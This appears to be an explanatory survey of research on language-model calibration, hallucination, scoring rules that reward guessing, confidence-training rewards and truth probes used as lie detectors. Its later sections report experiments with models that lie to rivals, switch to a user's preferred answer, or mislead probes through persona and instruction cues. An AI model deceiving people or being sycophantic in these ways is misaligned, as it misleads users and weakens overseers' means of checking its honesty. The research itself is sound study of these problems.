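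They therefore suppose that some unseen statements have an intermediate chance of being true. If that chance is 1/2, a model that samples such statements can expect one discovery for every falsehood. If it is 1/10, the model can expect one discovery for every nine falsehoods. They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with required properties and changes to DNA sequences with required effects. Models whose training data had a higher monofact rate made more correct proposals that were new to them. A high monofact rate therefore leads a model to make more new statements, and the share of these that are true depends on what the model can infer from the rest of its data.

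### Guesses and learned facts

The theorem allows a calibrated model's probabilities to distinguish facts from falsehoods, as the birthday model shows. About 20% of its answers are false, but it gives each learned date a probability of 1 and each guess a probability of 1/365. Withholding every answer with a probability below 1/2 would remove all the false answers, and the only true answers lost would be lucky guesses. The answer's probability has an AUROC above 0.999 for separating true answers from false ones. The model still states falsehoods because the software samples dates without excluding those with a low probability.

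Kalai and Vempala say that their result is compatible with evidence that models "know" when they are hallucinating. They would expect even a superintelligent model to hallucinate if its goal were to predict text. In an example from OpenAI that looks like this kind of guessing, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for an answer only if it knew. The theorem doesn't directly apply to DeepSeek-V3, which is post-trained, but a user who saw its answers vary would have had reason not to rely on any of them.

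The birthday model has no information about which of the 365 dates is right for someone missing from its training data. All of its classifier's mistakes come from these cases, where it rejects the true date along with the false ones. The model's probabilities therefore separate what it has learned from what it is guessing. This is enough to attach a warning to a guess, but not to recognise a true answer the model hasn't learned. A high probability indicates a true answer only because the theorem assumes error-free training text. A model that had learned the wrong answer "Sydney" from forum posts could also give it a high probability, and the filter would accept it.

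## How well models report their own uncertainty

Users rarely see the probabilities behind an assistant's answers, and few will ask the same question 50 times to estimate them. They can instead ask how sure the assistant is, or take a refusal to answer as a sign of uncertainty. The model generates both the stated confidence and the refusal as text, so neither has to agree with its probabilities for the answer. The birthday model's probabilities separate learned dates from guesses almost perfectly, but such a model could still write "95% sure" after every date.

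### Hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence averaged 88%, against an accuracy of 79%. They registered their analysis plan in advance, then asked eleven models to reason step by step and write a probability for each answer option. For three of the models, they also measured the probability the model assigned to the answer label, such as "C". The label probabilities were about as well calibrated as the stated ones, or slightly worse. The comparison slightly disadvantages the label probabilities, because once a model has written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning, "C" is very likely to come next whether or not it is right.

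The models are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in people in 1977. Michael and colleagues prefer an explanation that applies equally to people and programs. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does between an easy test and a hard one, which leaves it too low on the easy test and too high on the hard one. This is simpler than some explanations of human overconfidence, which appeal to motives such as the wish to think well of oneself.

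Part of the effect may also come from how researchers sort the tests. If a test counts as hard because models did badly on it, then bad luck alone can make a test look hard and the models look overconfident. Michael and colleagues therefore wrote LifeEval, a set of 808 questions whose difficulty they could calculate in advance. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US life tables, which list the chance of dying at each age. For a guess of k and a margin of r years, it is

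P = Σ S(i) × q(i), for every age i from k − r to k + r

Here S(i) is the probability that the person lives to age i, and q(i) is the probability that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Every answer in LifeEval therefore has a known probability of being right, unlike an answer to an ordinary quiz question.

With a margin of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%. The probability rose by 82 points and the confidence by only 46. This is the hard–easy effect (overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones), and it appears here without sorting the questions by results.

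The effect was much weaker in the five models that developers market as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, than in the six ordinary chat models:

| LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability that the guess was right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with the real probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
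| Rise in overconfidence when the best possible guess is 10 points less likely to be right | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, so both the reasoning and non-reasoning models guessed well. They differed mainly in how accurately they judged their guesses. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model from 2024, stated an average confidence of 80% and hardly lowered it for harder questions. The reasoning models were also generally newer and larger, so it isn't certain that reasoning caused the difference.

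LifeEval also tests an unusual kind of uncertainty. Nobody can tell from a person's sex and age when they will die, but a model that recalls the life tables can calculate the odds. When a model answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the uncertainty is about whether it has recalled the fact correctly, and no table lists the chance that it hasn't. Good results on LifeEval therefore show that a model can calculate and report a probability, but not that it can tell its correct recollections from its mistakes.

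### Answers presented as the model's own

The confidence a model states in an answer can depend on who appears to have given it. The software that runs an assistant marks each part of a conversation as the user's or the assistant's, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* used these markers in an experiment. The researchers took multiple-choice questions, inserted one of the options as the answer in either the user's or the assistant's part of the conversation, and asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. They repeated this for all four options, so three quarters of the answers were wrong.

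They tested six post-trained models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and later OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the assistant's:

| How the researchers measured confidence | Average rise, six models | Rise, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| A stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| A scale from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

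Assistants often agree too readily with their users, which would have produced the opposite result. The researchers suggest that the models treat an answer in the assistant's part of the conversation as one they must have been confident in, because otherwise they would have given a different one. That inference would be sensible if the models had chosen the answers, but the researchers had inserted them. On mathematics problems without listed options, the difference was still 10 to 20 points.

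Whether an answer is true doesn't depend on whether it appears in the user's or the assistant's part of the conversation, so a confidence score based only on the evidence for the answer would be the same in both. Only one of the four options can be true, so coherent credences would add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the totals averaged between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they came from the assistant. Moving an answer into the user's part therefore reduces overconfidence without any training, but the numbers remain incoherent.

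Base models' good calibration doesn't extend to the percentages they state either. For the base versions of the same six models, the probabilities of the answer labels had an average ECE of 0.06. When the researchers asked these base models for a percentage instead, the average ECE was 0.39. For the percentages that the post-trained versions stated in a chat, it was 0.61.

### Forecasting

Questions about future events are useful because no model can have memorised the answers. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. All the questions closed after October 1, 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. Nel prompted the models to answer "yes" or "no", to give the probability of "yes", and to be calibrated.

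Nel reports an ECE of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2, the worst of the five. But the GPT-5.2 figure is probably misleading. Only 40% of the questions turned out "yes", so the model must often have answered "no" to reach its accuracy of 65%. Yet it gave a number below 50% only once. It seems to have stated its confidence in whichever answer it gave, and the calculation then treated a "no" with 95% confidence as a 95% forecast of "yes". Comparing each model's average confidence in its own answers with its accuracy avoids the problem:

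| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 points |

All five models were overconfident, though by less than the published calibration errors suggest. Claude Opus 4.5 gave probabilities both above and below 50%, so its Brier score of 0.227 is meaningful. That score is only slightly better than the 0.24 a forecaster would get by giving every question a 40% chance.

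AI forecasting has improved greatly since then. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. But a forecasting system may use more than a single estimate from a single model. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, an account of forecasting tournaments for bots, most of the winners combine several forecasts, correct them for miscalibration and cap the most extreme ones. The winners also averaged about 1.7 sources of research, against 1.0 for the other bots. As with forecaster C, correcting forecasts afterwards can repair calibration but not discrimination. A winning bot's good calibration may therefore come partly from the surrounding software, while its ability to tell likely events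 from unlikely ones has to come from the model and its research.

### Declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers every question wrongly and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. For many uses, declining to answer would be better.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models report their own uncertainty. An automated system wrote 6,000 difficult questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no search tools and were prompted to answer only if they were confident. A second model then graded each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct because it isn't precise enough, and 28.0 is incorrect. A reply such as "I'm not certain"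 counts as not attempted.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, then

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it didn't answer correctly, not out of all questions.

In the first results, from November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, or 49% of all questions. Its net score was therefore about −10.

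The best models have since become much better. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Given its net score, it must have been wrong on 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions and given a partial answer or none on the other 10%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 22/32, or about 69%.

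A similar calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon starts from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate of 11%. It must have been right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%. The third model in the table, Claude 4.5 Haiku, is from the 2025 results, so it answered a somewhat different set of questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
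|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 93% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 42% |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku gave wrong answers equally often, but Haiku's hallucination rate is much lower because the rate is a share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and Haiku failed on far more of them. A definite answer from Fable was therefore more likely to be right. The last column is the most useful for judging whether to trust a definite answer, and Gemini 4 Carbon does best there.

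A model can also have a low hallucination rate while answering few questions. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate, 4%, but isn't among the three with the highest net scores, so it can't have got more than about 48% of the questions right. Perhaps it declines many questions that it could have answered.

Knowing more doesn't necessarily make it easier for a model to decide when to decline a question. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, whereas a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

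### Why accuracy grading rewards guessing

A model with no information about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing has an expected score of 1/365 and declining to answer has a score of 0. Under this scoring, a guess never scores lower than declining, however unsure the model is.

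Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used language model tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, but may still score an honest refusal lower than a passable answer with factual errors. Developers use such tests to choose between versions of a model, so a version that declines to answer when unsure may lose to one that guesses.

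A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and declining earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, we set L/(1 + L) = t and solve for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

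| Threshold t | Penalty L |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

If a right answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. A penalty of 2 lowers that threshold to 2/3. The net score of AA-Omniscience has a penalty of 1, so a model maximises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. An examiner can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for declining, where t is the confidence threshold.

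Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no scoring rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
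| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without a stated rule, o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, despite giving almost four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt tells both models to guess, GPT-5-mini scores higher.

With no stated rule, 43% of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were right. When told to guess, it answered an additional 62% or so of all the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 points. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right. The model had therefore mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, so its decisions to decline were quite informative about its accuracy.

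Models can still answer too often when told the stakes. Kalai and colleagues gave the same questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. All four declined more often as the threshold rose, but they all scored below zero at 0.75 and 0.9, where the equivalent penalties for a wrong answer are 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

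In one simple check, the model answered twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. Without a stated rule, the check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a penalty of 1, the check raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28.

### Training models to report confidence

Developers can also put the incentive into the training. Reinforcement learning often gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Suppose the model must also state a confidence q, and the reward subtracts the squared error of that number:

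Reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

For a given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is right, p, so the model does best to report its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best to choose the answer that is most likely to be right. With a p of 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.20 for stating 100%.

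The reward needs both parts because a model scored only on squared error could get a perfect score of 0 by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Under the same scoring, a model that honestly stated 60% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being correct would score −0.24 on average.

Mehul Damani and colleagues' RLCR method (2025) likewise trains a model to state a confidence with each answer and rewards confidence that matches whether the answer is correct. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way and found that its stated confidence was still unstable. After one fixed answer, several different confidence numbers each had a substantial probability of coming next, and replies with the same meaning came with different numbers. A stated confidence is thus itself randomly sampled, so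 a user who asks again may see a different number.

Yu and colleagues therefore train how much the model's answers vary, rather than a stated confidence number. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), samples eight answers to each question and gives each right answer a reward of 1. Each answer also gets a second reward, equal to the share of the other seven that agree with it if it is right, or disagree with it if it is wrong.

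Suppose four of the eight answers to the question about Australia are "Canberra", three are "Sydney" and one is "Melbourne". With equal weight on the two rewards, they come to:

| Answer | For being right | For agreement or disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 1.43 |
| Sydney | 0 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 7/7 = 1 | 1 |

The method needs the first reward because the second alone would favour "Melbourne" over "Canberra". Among the wrong answers, the second reward favours the one that no other answer matches. During training, right answers should come to agree with each other while wrong ones come to differ, which should make semantic entropy, the measure of spread from Farquhar and colleagues, a better guide to accuracy. Yu and colleagues convert this entropy into a confidence between 0 and 1 by raising e to the power of minus the entropy.

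They trained three models on 10,000 questions from one dataset, HotpotQA, and tested them on new questions from it and on three other datasets. The table gives the average ECE and then the average AUROC over all four:

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 0.173, 0.75 | 0.259, 0.79 | 0.201, 0.74 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.186, 0.77 | 0.258, 0.78 | 0.206, 0.75 |
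| RLCR | 0.163, 0.70 | 0.199, 0.70 | 0.184, 0.68 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.197, 0.78 | 0.122, 0.76 | 0.133, 0.80 |
| CSR | 0.108, 0.83 | 0.111, 0.87 | 0.130, 0.80 |

RLCR and Rewarding Doubt both train a model to state its confidence, and their rows use the number it writes. The other rows use the spread of the model's answers, so the comparison is partly between two ways of measuring confidence. RLCR improved the calibration of all three models compared with no further training, but the stated numbers ranked right answers above wrong ones less well than the spread of answers had before RLCR training. Rewarding Doubt came close to CSR with Mistral, but Mistral's accuracy fell by more than half on two of the datasets it hadn't been trained on.

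The trivia questions, which were not part of the training, are the best test of what the models can tell apart. CSR changed each model's accuracy by about one percentage point or less, but the AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.90 for Llama, from 0.83 to 0.91 for Qwen and from 0.79 to 0.85 for Mistral. The models hadn't learned more of the answers, but their answers now gave a clearer indication of whether they were right. To do this on new questions, a model must use some cue that differs between the questions it tends to get right and those it tends to get wrong. The cue could be as simple as how familiar the names in the question are.

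## Whether a model's internal activity marks statements as true

Information about truth could be lost before a model produces an answer or assigns a probability to text, as seems to have happened with the Hindi statements that Srey and colleagues tested. Researchers therefore also examine the numbers the network computes before it produces any output. They train simple classifiers, called truth probes, to tell from these numbers whether a statement is true.

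### How to build a truth probe

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Information only flows forward through the text, so the vector for "The" in "The city of Paris is in France" cannot reflect anything about France. Researchers therefore usually take the vector at or near the end of the sentence.

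Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard recipe. They run a model on about 1,100 labelled statements, half of them true, and record the vector h for each statement at one layer. They then subtract the average vector μ and look for weights w that make

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(h − μ)))

as close as possible to the labels. The term w·(h − μ) multiplies each number in the vector by its weight and adds up the products. If the vectors had only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1, a statement at 0.5 and −0.4 from the average would get 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.4, or a probability of 0.80. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a statement scores higher the further along this "truth direction" its vector lies. The language model itself doesn't change.

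A classifier with thousands of weights can easily pick up peculiarities of its training statements, so the important test is on statements of a new kind. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "Scandium has the atomic number of 21". They trained probes, which were small nonlinear neural networks, on five topics at a time and tested them on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, and found accuracy between 69% and 97% on new topics. The highest figure was for statements about capitals, which overlapped with the training statements about cities.

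Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It uses pairs like "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe gives them the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, but it also rewards extreme numbers, however confident the language model is. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a penalty of 0.16, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a penalty of 0.0001. The probe's outputs are therefore not credences. The probe may also track a property other than truth, since "most people believe this" also tends to hold for exactly one statement in each pair. On LLaMA 30b, Levinstein and Herrmann easily found probes with a very low penalty, but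 these probes were only 50% to 57% accurate.

### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested the labelled method on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83% to 37–41%. About half of the negated sentences were true, and reversing every prediction would have made the probes more accurate. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

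A probe would fail in this way if it responded to familiar pairings of words:

| Statement | True? | Familiar pairing? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

The two properties always agree on the affirmative statements and are always opposite on the negated ones, so affirmative statements alone cannot show which property a probe detects, however many are used.

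Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes on larger models transfer much better, including to negated statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording could explain their results, using classifiers that saw only short sequences of words from each statement. These classifiers did little better than chance on most of the datasets and transferred less well than the probes. But a probe can outperform a wording classifier without detecting truth. When the training statements used "larger" to compare two numbers and the test statements used "smaller", the wording classifier got every statement wrong. The probe for a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model got 7% right, and the probe for the 70-billion-parameter model got 55%, about as good as guessing.

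*Truth is Universal*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, explains the negation failure with two directions. One separates true from false in all statements. The other, the polarity direction, separates them in affirmative statements but points the opposite way in negated ones. Suppose a true statement lies g units along the general direction and, if it is affirmative, p units along the polarity direction. A true negated statement then lies at g and −p. A probe trained only on affirmative statements has weights in proportion to g and p, which gives

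Score of a true affirmative statement = g² + p²

Score of a true negated statement = g² − p²

False statements get the same scores with the sign reversed. If p is larger than g, the probe therefore ranks negated statements backwards.

Poulis and colleagues found that the relative strength of the polarity direction and the general direction changes from layer to layer. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the polarity direction accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. The two are about equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominates in later layers. Consistent with this, probes trained on simple statements about cities are almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 on, but have an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions between layers 4 and 10. From the middle layers on, they work well on both. High accuracy on familiar statements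 is therefore a poor guide to which layer to use. The choice of layer does not fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result from LLaMA 30b, because they took their vectors from the last nine of 60 layers, though their model was also older and their statements more varied.

### Why predicting text could produce a truth direction

Pretraining data doesn't label statements as true or false, but tracking truth might still help a model predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the earth is flat.

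Indirect evidence that false claims cluster comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled about 2% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as they would be by chance. The evidence is only indirect because the label normally means that the article presents an event as not having happened, so an accurate report that nobody was hurt would count.

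The main experiment uses an artificial language. Each training example is a subject and its attribute, followed by another subject and its attribute, much like "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ both attributes are right, and otherwise both are random. A model that can tell whether the first attribute is right can predict the second one better. If there are many possible attributes, this lowers the average penalty for the second one by

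−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

The gain is 0.69 when half the examples are true, and only 0.06 when 99% of them are.

Even when 99% of the training examples were true, a single-layer model learned, in two phases, to distinguish true examples from false ones. Within about 1,000 batches, it had memorised which attribute belongs to each subject, and it predicted that attribute even when the first half of the example was false. A linear classifier could separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, the model began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability after a false first half.

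Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a simplified version of the model does this. It adds the vectors for a subject and an attribute, transformed so that they partly cancel when the subject and attribute match, so a mismatched pair leaves a longer vector. The network then rescales every vector to the same length, which stretches the short ones more. After a matching pair, the memorised attribute for the next subject therefore scores higher relative to its competitors, which makes the prediction more confident. The researchers prove that without the rescaling, no linear classifier could separate matching from mismatched pairs at the first attribute.

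Small networks with two to nine layers went through the same phases when trained on sentences about real people and places. An ordinary pretrained model, Llama-3-8B, also behaved as the hypothesis predicts. It assigned the correct word about one-fifth as much probability after two false sentences as after two true ones.

However, "true" in the artificial language means only the attribute that most often follows a subject. In the invented corpus about Australia, where "Sydney" is the answer in 70% of the passages, this mechanism would put "Sydney" on the true side. The errors in the experiment are also random, so no wrong answer becomes common. Krestnikov's small models likewise favoured correct answers mostly when the errors were unpredictable. The mechanism therefore explains how a model could learn to mark statements that match the most common claim in its training text, which is nearly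 the same as marking truth where the text is mostly right.

### How widely one direction applies

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others. The fictional statements counted as true include "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". A probe this general marks correct statements about a novel and about chemistry in the same way, so it can't by itself pick out facts about the real world. The model may still distinguish those facts along another direction in its internal activity.

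The same probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the sycophancy test, the model answered a science question, then got the same question from a user who claimed to have a PhD and preferred another answer. Ying and colleagues counted switching to the user's answer as a lie. But an expert's opinion is evidence, and a model that switches for that reason isn't lying, so some of the labels may be wrong. In the other test, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, which made true statements the unexpected ones. The probes did not consistently follow either the truth or the prompt.

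A probe trained on all the types of data together did well on each, so a shared direction exists, even though training on a single type doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues also removed directions one at a time and found that some work for only one type of truth and others work for several.

They could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer by comparing its weights a with the weights b of a probe trained on the new type. The measure is

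similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ describes how the activations vary across the test statements. Suppose the vectors have two numbers that vary independently, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the second with one of 0.1. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so the ordinary measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, is 0. With Σ included, the similarity is (100 − 0.01)/(100 + 0.01) = 0.9998, because the number on which they disagree hardly varies. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

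The 98% is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. The second probe was trained on statements of the new type and separates them almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate with the second probe's must also do well. The result explains why earlier researchers found nearly perpendicular probes that still agreed, but calculating the measure requires labels for the new type.

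Probes trained on the factual types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the post-trained versions, the AUROC was 0.59 for the smaller model and 0.62 for the larger one. Post-training evidently changes how the signals for the factual types and sycophancy relate to each other, but these results don't establish that the change makes models more sycophantic.

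Probes also do worse on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on such statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities got only 0.57 on the longer lists. In arithmetic, probes worked for single sums but deteriorated quickly with more steps. A probe trained on two-step calculations stayed below 0.65 on three-step ones. Perhaps the models had not computed the answers by the end of the sentence, so there was nothing for a probe to find. The researchers didn't test whether the models could answer these questions correctly.

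When even a short question, "Is the following correct?", came before simple factual statements, the direction that best separated true from false was almost perpendicular to the one for the statements alone. Probes trained without the question sometimes failed at particular layers. But the question also helped some probes generalize. For a probe trained on single sums, it raised the average AUROC on statements about cities from 0.96 to 1.0.

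### What else a probe might be tracking

In a typical training set for a probe, true statements are also ones that the model is likely to produce, that a helpful assistant would endorse and that most people accept. The probe could track any of these properties instead of truth. Distinguishing between two of them requires statements that have one but not the other.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three tests of this kind. In each of them, the rival property points to the false answer. The table gives the AUROC for a probe trained on plain statements about cities and translations, for one trained on the same statements in a chat, and for a new probe:

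| Rival property | How the false answer comes to have it | Plain statements | Chat | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely text | Earlier questions in the prompt have wrong answers, which a scoring rule rewards | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The speaker's belief | The model plays a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 | 0.621 | 0.791 | 1.000 |
| Following instructions | Only the false answer uses the requested type of brackets | 0.070 | 0.105 | 1.000 |

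The probes trained on simple facts passed the likelihood test, so they don't just measure how probable a sentence is. But on the third test, they ranked nearly all the false answers above the true ones. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that post-training links truth to compliance, because developers teach models to be honest and a false answer is therefore also a failure to comply. Some other probes failed the likelihood test, and all the earlier probes the researchers examined failed at least one of the tests.

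The new probe's training data includes questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, so that the true answer is unlikely and goes against the instruction. This separates truth from likelihood and obedience, so the probe's perfect scores are unsurprising. A test with 15 personas, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, is a better check. Each persona prompt is paired with a true answer and with the persona's own false answer, and the probe has to rank the true one higher. The new probe scored 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B, while the probes trained on plain statements and on chats scored 0.607 and 0.885. On another model, Gemma 4, an earlier probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 with the personas, so it must have been tracking something that none of the three tests covers.

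Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that a probe's score can easily mislead. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those cases could be tracking either. With a rival they are always opposite, so a score with an AUROC of a for the true bit has an AUROC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer. In a Gemma model that had learned to lie to every rival, a probe trained on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when tested on rival cases. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score did not mean that the true bit was missing from them. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples and may simply detect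 a copy of the bit from the prompt, so the experiment is better evidence about how to interpret probes than about what models know.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used outdated ideas to separate truth from what people believe. They had Llama 3.3 70B play Darwin and other historical characters, and used a probe of its internal activity to score false statements that people of the time accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". On a scale from 0 for the average false statement to 1 for the average true one, training the model to answer in character raised these statements' scores by only 0.05. The model spoke as Darwin without its activity marking his errors as true. However, the errors scored 0.43, and they had scored nearly as high before the training, so the probe may respond partly to how plausible a statement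 sounds.

Modern texts mostly reject the aether, so this test doesn't separate truth from what the training text usually says. That would take statements that most of the text gets wrong but whose truth the model could work out from other information. For example, the text might usually name the wrong capital for Australia but also report that the country's parliament sits in Canberra. None of these experiments includes such statements. Von Klinski and colleagues, for example, left out the questions that the ordinary assistant got wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and that for those statements "true" nearly coincides with "found in many textbooks". A probe could therefore get every label right by tracking what a careful, well-informed writer would say.

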